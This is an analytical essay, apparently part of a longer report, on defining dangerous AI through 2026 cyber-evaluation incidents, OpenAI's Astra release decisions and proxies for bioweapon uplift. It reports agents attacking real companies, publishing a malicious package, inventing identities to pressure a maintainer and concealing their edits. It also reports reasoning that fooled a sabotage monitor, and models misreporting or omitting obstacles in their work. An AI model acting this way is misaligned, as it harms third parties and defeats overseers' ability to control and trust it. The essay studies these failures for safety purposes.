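Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged that the company was outside their task. In other tests in 2026, agents attacked real organisations while saying they were part of the exercise. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, and UK AISI reported a related one on 4 August. These incidents make "dangerous" harder to define, because an agent that sincerely mistakes a real company for a practice target may seem less dangerous than one that knows the company is real.

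### Three incidents in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model broke into real systems in six of those runs.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Anthropic. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the practice machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and nobody noticed. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards but left the models' safety training in place. The tests had no access to Anthropic's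 sensitive systems or customer data, but outsiders' systems were much less protected.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. It was supposed to attack a fictional one, but when it got stuck, it found a real company with almost the same name. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but never stopped for that reason. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that in the most aggressive run, the model downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account.

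Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It worked hard to register an account, and at one point tried to find money to pay for a phone number. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One company's system leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the company's live database.

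The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so it looked for the target elsewhere. It scanned about 9,000 addresses, broke into systems unrelated to the test and downloaded files, assuming the systems were other contestants' targets. When it recognised a real company's name, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

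Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the end of the month hadn't noticed the intrusions.

### What one run in 23,500 can tell us

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This says something about how well a tester has to look. If Anthropic had checked 10,000 of these runs at random, the chance of finding none of the six would have been:

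(1 − 6/141,006)^10,000 ≈ 65%

Anthropic admits that before July it generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had ended, so it could easily have missed all six.

The figure doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real company when it can. To estimate that, we would need the number of runs in which the internet was open and the intended target was out of reach. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in many of these Claude may never have had a reason to look for it. The six runs also aren't independent, since four came from one exercise with an unluckily chosen name. If we count three incidents instead of six runs, the statistical uncertainty alone spans rates from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000.

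The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, in a set of runs with internet access that it had overlooked. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but that rate would be an even worse measure of propensity, because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

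### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models to attack something and wrongly told them that they couldn't reach anything real. The connection was open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. They pursued no goals of their own, and the newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. On this view, better-configured machines and a more accurate prompt would have prevented the harm.

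The same report contains evidence against this. A false statement in the prompt can explain why a model starts to attack a real system, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 correctly described the harm its plan would do on the real internet, then accepted weak reasons for thinking that it wasn't on the real internet. Anthropic conceded even then that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were "short of ideal behavior".

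If an instructor told a trainee locksmith that every house on a street was a mock-up, and the trainee broke into one that was real, we would mostly blame the instructor. But we would also blame the trainee if she found family photographs inside, remarked that this would be burglary if anyone lived there, and decided that the house must be a very detailed mock-up.

Anthropic later came to largely agree with this view. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), it says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them. It now sees two alignment faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

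To test for bias, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call in its run, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Some of this gap must arise because the copies were asked directly, while the original had to raise the subject itself and didn't in 27% of its actions. But in the other 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, so it was usually wrong.

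The researchers also replayed the runs from chosen points after editing the text in the model's context. This shows whether the edits change the model's behaviour.

| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | It said the system might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
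| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It accessed or attacked the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | The rate fell to 23%, mostly harmless reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | The rate fell to 0% |
| Internal model | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the target was real | It stopped in every replay, up from 5.5% |

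Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. Whether it thought it had permission did matter, but it hardly ever considered the question. When asked directly, it claimed in 75% of cases that it was authorised. When the researchers then asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no authorisation.

The result for Mythos 5 is more worrying, because its stated belief seems to have had little influence on its actions until the evidence was beyond doubt. In one replay, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2% instead of stopping. A 5% chance is high for this kind of action, since an agent that took that risk 20 times would attack one real target on average. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found weak signs that the model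 had doubts it hadn't expressed, but considers them inconclusive.

The 5.5% in the last row weakens the most reassuring part of the July report. The researchers replayed the moment when the internal model had stopped and let it continue for up to ten actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If that chance were the same and independent for every stretch of ten actions, the model would have had a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

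Despite this evidence, there was an operational failure. Both models would probably have done no harm if the testers had given them a working way to stop. In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to end the task, but a wrong setting made the command fail. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. When the researchers offered the internal model a working way to give up without a penalty, the model took it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

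METR is investigating all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff, but doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. Two of its other publications are easily mistaken for those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. METR's report of 5 November is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the hacking investigation.

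### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. It also built a monitor for its agents. If an agent tries to probe its sandbox, the monitor blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. The sandbox should have no internet connection by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should also check that the task can be solved and state which targets and actions are allowed.

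Under one of the new rules, testers should write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is an instruction, so it still applies if the sandbox is misconfigured and the model can get online. The old wording would then be false, and the model may use it as a reason to treat whatever it finds as simulated.

Telling the model the limits of its task once may not be enough during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the researchers reminded it of those limits immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule at the top of the prompt could be hundreds of actions back by the time it applies.

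### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI had opened its connection on purpose, whereas the open connection in Anthropic's tests was a mistake. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs on two simulated networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

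On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. The investigation found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

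Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the two models were equally prone to this, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned action only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

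In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful rather than on any technical barrier.

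Anthropic's September assessment says that in the company's own four incidents, Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. The AISI case shows that the same model, Mythos 5, could conceal its actions when a stranger objected. The case also makes the false sentence in Anthropic's prompt a less convincing excuse, because Mythos 5 attacked real targets in a test where it was supposed to have internet access. AISI still can't say when the agent understood its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

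AISI calls actions beyond the scope of the test "unsanctioned", and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) defines the word as going beyond the test's "intended scope". But the testers had never told the agents what that scope was. AISI had not told them to keep away from real people or avoid deception, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits.

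I think AISI is right to call these actions unsanctioned, even though, strictly speaking, the agents broke a rule that only the testers could see. A security consultant doesn't need to be told not to invent people to deceive a volunteer programmer, and some agents did this even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Less extreme actions, such as scanning an unfamiliar server, would be much harder to judge without a written rule.

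AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has so far scanned about 40,000 transcripts from its older tests for similar behaviour.

### Testing the same conduct in a simulation

A full simulation lets testers look for this behaviour without exposing anyone to it. Anthropic has built simulated tests based on its own incidents and AISI's, and now runs them on new models before release. In one, the agent gets a capture-the-flag exercise on a realistic simulated internet, and can solve it only by going outside the stated scope. The test shows whether the agent will publish malicious packages, attack outside services or try to deceive the people who review code.

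Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to say what they would do on the real internet. Some of these actions could come from a model that would attack anyone, and others from a model that had worked out it was in a simulation.

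As in Siren, the newer models' lower rate could reflect better training or suspicion that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about whether training or suspicion explains the newer models' improvement.

### Is the danger in the act, the belief or the configuration?

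Commentators on AISI's report differ on where the danger came from. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this conduct "genie behavior", which attributes the danger to the agents. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the institute itself had "accidentally attacked other companies".

Willison's wording fits the actual-harm meaning of "dangerous". Without an open connection, none of these agents could have reached anyone, and Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the sandboxes had been sealed as planned. But the configuration can't explain why models behaved differently in the same test. A developer also needs to know in advance what a model will do on a badly configured machine, especially as customers will configure most of the machines it works on.

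Knowing what a model believed helps explain what went wrong. Opus 4.7 needs to learn to check whether it has permission, whereas Mythos 5 needs to take the possibility of real harm seriously while it is still unsure. But a model's belief is a poor test of whether something dangerous happened, because it is hard to establish. Anthropic had the full transcripts, the model itself and tools for inspecting its internal activity, and after several weeks it still couldn't say whether Mythos 5 was sincere. A company that only uses the model would have much less evidence.

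Excusing harmful acts whenever a model says it thought they were simulated could also make a model that talks itself into this belief look safer than one that admits its doubts. Anthropic found no sign that its reinforcement learning had made such biased reasoning more common, but the reasoning did mislead one of the monitors it used to check for sabotage and extreme recklessness. When Anthropic tried this monitor on the Mythos 5 run, it read the model's reasoning, accepted the arguments that the environment was simulated, and raised no alarm.

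Dangerous conduct is therefore best defined by what the agent does. Testers should count any action beyond what the agent was authorised to do as dangerous, whatever the agent believed and whether or not the sandbox contained it. This would include the attacks in Anthropic's simulations, although they hurt nobody. The rule is fair only if testers state the limits in advance, which neither Anthropic nor AISI had done in the tests that reached real systems.

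A strict rule will sometimes count an honest and reasonable mistake against an agent. The internal model at least spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, although it interpreted the results with a bias. But an agent that can't tell whether a target is real can still behave well by stopping and reporting the problem, as long as the testers have given it a working way to do so.

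## Danger as ability and danger as conduct: OpenAI's two Astra decisions

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the top level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, but held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it had behaved in tests. The first decision was mainly about capability and the second about propensity. OpenAI's policy defines levels of capability and attaches rules to each, but has no such levels for propensity.

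### What "High" and "Critical" mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. In a summary of the policy, OpenAI explains that a High model could amplify existing paths to severe harm, whereas a Critical one could open new ones. These are the rules for cybersecurity:

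| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Have strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misaligned conduct before large-scale internal use |
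| Critical | Find unknown flaws and write working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal | "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", how well protected a "hardened" system is, or which systems are "critical". If a model broke into three well-protected systems and failed on seven others, two careful readers could disagree about its level. In late 2025 OpenAI made the boundary between High and Critical less clear by describing High models as ones that can, for example, develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems. That is close to the framework's definition of Critical, which mainly adds "many",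 "all severity levels" and the absence of human help.

The requirements are vague too. The duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and the framework gives examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical. At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that this phrase would fit any level of dangerous capability and so does very little to clarify what High requires.

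OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is the marginal-risk reasoning from the first section, with conditions that give some protection against a race to the bottom on safeguards.

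### How a test result becomes a level

OpenAI begins with automated tests. As Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, it tests a version of the model that rarely refuses and gives it the best tools available. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance which score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The committee can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as an attack by human experts or tests by an outside organisation.

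The committee uses "holistic judgment" to determine the level, considering how reliable the tests are as well as the scores. This makes sense, since a model may have seen the answers during training or may be sandbagging. But two committees could reach different verdicts from the same results, so the process doesn't meet the first section's standard that evaluators with the same resources should agree.

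The committee also judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and can do so without the committee. OpenAI's leadership appoints the committee's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts may give advice, but nobody outside OpenAI has a vote.

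It is unclear how many of the staff behind this process remain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

### Acting before the tests were conclusive

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026. Based on a few days of testing and the opinions of experts, the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, though it didn't yet claim that Astra had them. Even so, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

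OpenAI had taken precautions under uncertainty before. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity, and first treated a model as High in February 2026.

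The framework supports this approach because it requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical as well as for those that already have. It also treats the result of any capability test as a lower bound, so an unfinished model that scores just below a threshold in early tests may already be above it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds a more specific reason. It says Astra could cause severe harm if malicious people used it or if the model itself took unauthorised actions. OpenAI can reduce the danger of misuse by restricting access. The danger of unauthorised actions exists as soon as the model can run commands, including during training and testing. A developer that waits for proof may have to get it by running a dangerous model in a sandbox too weak to contain it. OpenAI had recently faced this problem with other models in the Hugging Face incident.

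The costs are also very unequal. A precaution is worth taking if:

cost of precaution < reduction in probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose a pause costs $1 billion, an invented figure, and the harm would cost $200 billion, near the bottom of OpenAI's definition of severe. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that harm by more than half a percentage point. OpenAI didn't publish a calculation like this, but it would be hard to show that a model that may have Critical capabilities posed less risk than that.

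### The August pauses

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face incident. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored code execution in a more secure form fairly quickly. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

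OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. A strict reader of the framework might object that OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra until it had a standard for safeguards on Critical models. OpenAI could answer that it hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that it had set new security requirements before restarting the run. *Path to Astra* describes only in general terms what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve, such as that they must "robustly prevent" misuse, and gives no number that outsiders could check.

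OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. But *Path to Astra* uses the 2025 definitions and mentions no new version, so OpenAI apparently rated its first Critical model before making that update.

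### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of these flaws in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

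These results are better evidence than the perfect score, which doesn't show how far Astra's ability exceeds what the test can measure and might partly reflect memorised answers. A new attack on well-protected software can't come from memory. But a browser and an operating system aren't obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to judge how far Astra's skill would extend to others. It chose the stricter rating on 1 September, and erring in that direction is safer.

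### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers got its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend them to more people doing defensive work through its Daybreak Blue programme. The safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

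The first layer of protection is the model's own refusals. In tests with disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten attempts would get at least one past Astra with a probability of:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

OpenAI therefore can't rely on refusals alone. It adds filters, refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and looks for patterns across conversations. The 59% figure doesn't account for these extra safeguards or for how useful a single answer would be. A serious attack would probably require many answers.

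OpenAI relied partly on tests of conduct to assess unauthorised actions by the model itself. It gave the models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and added bait that would let them cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the bait in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% and 0% for what seems to be the same kind of test. In another test, a second model had just rejected one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the decision.

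Other results were less impressive. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Like the anti-scheming training of 2025, Astra's training seems to have worked much better on purpose-built tests than in ordinary work. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), Astra also sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated cyber tests by UK AISI.

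Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card now explains how the bait test relates to the model's training, and states that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI should have given readers this information on the day of release, when it was advertising the 0% result.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, including when customers use it. This is a sensible second safeguard, but it may be weaker than it was for earlier models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* says the main tension is that the model behaves better in tests while its written reasoning becomes harder to monitor. If a model's reasoning reveals less, testers are also less likely to discover that it behaved well because it suspected a test.

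### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced in late September that it wouldn't. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

Origo, drawing on reports by Wired and Ars Technica, says OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met obstacles. In tests it sometimes went too far, much like the persistent agents in the Hugging Face incident. It tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely to mislead users about what it had or hadn't done. The faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false report may not find out that the agent exceeded its permissions.

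The public accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the decision, including how often the model failed, how many tests OpenAI ran, how serious the worst case was and what result would have been good enough. They also give no figures comparing GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 Astra. A model that exceeded its scope in 0.1% of tasks and one that did so in 20% could both fit OpenAI's description. OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing an unfavourable result, since it could have delayed the release without giving a reason.

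The framework has no threshold for this kind of failure, but such a failure can weaken the case that a model is safe. To show that a capable model won't cause severe harm by itself, OpenAI can argue that the model can't act autonomously, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that monitors would stop it, or that the system around it limits what it can do. The framework's examples of evidence against the claim that a model follows instructions include trying to escape a container and lying to a user, which are very similar to GPT-6.1's faults.

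### Should conduct count for more than ability?

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | It could break into well-protected systems | It exceeded its permissions and misreported its work |
| Meaning of "dangerous" | Capability | Propensity, measured partly by breaches of scope |
| Limit applied | The published Critical threshold | An internal standard with no published number |
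| Decision | Release, with the strongest cyber functions restricted | No public release |

At first sight, OpenAI seems to have treated bad conduct as worse than a dangerous ability. There is a good argument for this. A company can restrict a capability by giving advanced hacking functions only to people it trusts, who can use them to repair software. A tendency to exceed permissions is much harder to restrict because it can appear in any task, including one for a well-meaning user. In terms of the formula from the first section, GPT-6 Astra had a high chance of success if it attempted something harmful, but OpenAI believed that attempts would be rare. GPT-6.1 was presumably about as capable, and OpenAI had evidence that it would make more attempts.

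The delay was also affordable. OpenAI released a replacement about seven weeks later, and customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

The main argument against this ordering is that testers can measure capability more reliably than conduct. A working exploit proves that a model can write one, but passing a conduct test may only mean that the model recognised the test, or that the testers didn't think of the situation in which it would fail. If OpenAI lets good conduct make up for a Critical capability, it relies on the less reliable measurement in the case where a mistake would do the most harm. Good conduct also doesn't rule out misuse, since a person who gets past the safeguards supplies the bad intentions.

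Commercial interests could also explain both decisions. Businesses don't want an agent that ignores its permissions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a reason to withhold GPT-6.1 even without concern about severe harm. Withholding GPT-6 Astra would have left it without a product that customers wanted. The two decisions are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would act if safety and sales clearly conflicted.

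Some of the danger also remains when a model is withheld from the public. *Path to Astra* says that the risk of unauthorised actions applies during internal development, and Origo reports that OpenAI may use the base of GPT-6.1 for further training. For this kind of fault, the conditions in which staff continue to run the model matter more than the decision not to release it.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 seems right on balance, and its release of GPT-6 Astra is harder to defend. But the two decisions are more consistent than they look. Astra's capability determined how much protection it needed, and its good results on conduct were part of the case for release. Once a model can do severe harm, the case for releasing it has to rest on conduct, monitoring and containment, and GPT-6.1 failed on conduct.

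This gives conduct tests a lot of weight, though they have no published pass mark. OpenAI does have a written standard for conduct, the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new version makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation, and that OpenAI admits its current models don't fully reflect it. Since no current model fully meets the standard, OpenAI can use it to guide training but not to decide which models to release.

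### The September pause and safety cases

In September an agent escaped its sandbox again when a model in training used a misconfigured network setting to reach the internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That was faster than the eight days OpenAI had needed in July, but the sandbox had still failed despite the repairs made over the summer.

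OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, a broader pause than the one in August. OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. Bloomberg reported on 17 November that training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

In September OpenAI also proposed that a safety case should come before a frontier training run, which trains a model at the limit of current ability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from older industries where failures can kill people.

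Under a capability threshold, developers can carry on until a test shows that the model has crossed it, whereas a safety case requires them to show that the work is safe enough before they start. Before the training run that went wrong in September, for example, OpenAI would have had to argue that the model couldn't reach the internet and support this with evidence, perhaps from attacks on the sandbox by its own models. A good reviewer would then have asked what would happen if a network setting was wrong.

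A safety case written before training can't include tests of the model itself, because the model doesn't exist yet. Developers can test earlier models, but the new one may be more capable or behave differently, as GPT-6.1 did. The argument therefore has to depend mostly on the sandbox and the monitoring, and developers have to repeat it as the model changes. A safety case is also only as reliable as its reviewer. If the company writes the argument, chooses the evidence and approves the result, it can persuade itself to start training.

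OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) confirms that the company has introduced safety cases. Models must now pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and another before outside release. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's conduct, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Alignment matters more later, as the model gets wider access. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement sounds optional.

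### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports from the system card that OpenAI again gives a Critical rating for cybersecurity and, for the first time in an external release, a High rating for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, the self-improvement rating requires strong security controls but no particular safeguards against misuse.

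The results on conduct are more troubling. OpenAI gave GPT-6.1's misleading reports as one of its two reasons for holding the model back, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz, the card says that GPT-6.2 is more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work and shows more evaluation awareness. GPT-6.2 may still be much more honest than GPT-6.1. Without GPT-6.1's results or a pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the misleading reporting or accepted more of it.

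## A danger that cannot be tested directly: Anthropic's limits for chemical and biological weapons

OpenAI could run Astra's attacks on a browser to find out whether they worked, but nobody can do the same with a biological weapon. A sandbox can hold a model's plan, but it can't show whether a living organism would behave as the plan predicts, and making the weapon to find out would be illegal and extremely dangerous. The outcome also depends on a person, who has to understand the instructions, notice mistakes and do skilled work by hand. A model could be dangerous in this way just by answering questions well, without making any tool calls.

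Testers therefore rely on proxies, which are things they can measure and which should rise and fall with the danger.

### Knowledge tests, expert review and trials of uplift

Knowledge tests are the easiest proxy to run. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of tests of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, distinguishes tests of what a model knows from tests that give it practical research tasks. Models now do very well on both. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every AI agent tested beat the median human expert on three computer-based biology tasks, although the agents did worse on the one that needed new reasoning. Such tests are quick to repeat, but they don't show what a person could do with the model's answers.

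In expert review, specialists work with the model through each stage of a weapons project and judge how much it helps. They can catch errors that an automatic scorer would miss. But few people have the knowledge to do this, and even these specialists are judging a plan that nobody will carry out.

The third proxy measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. Researchers divide participants at random into two groups, give only one of them the model, and compare the results:

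uplift = success rate with the model / success rate without it

Researchers use a written plan or a safe laboratory exercise in place of the real task to avoid doing anything harmful, and which one they choose seems to affect the results a lot. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet, and contrasts it with much weaker results in the laboratory. Anthropic's own trials have had varied results too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift from Claude 3, and a later one that found an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, where 1 means that the model makes no difference.

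Small trials can be hard to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which 20 novices wrote plans using either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, so the other three accounted for the whole difference. Beam's developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But everyone in the trial used a model, so it couldn't measure uplift as defined above, and it was far too small to rule out help that only a few novices can use.

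### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

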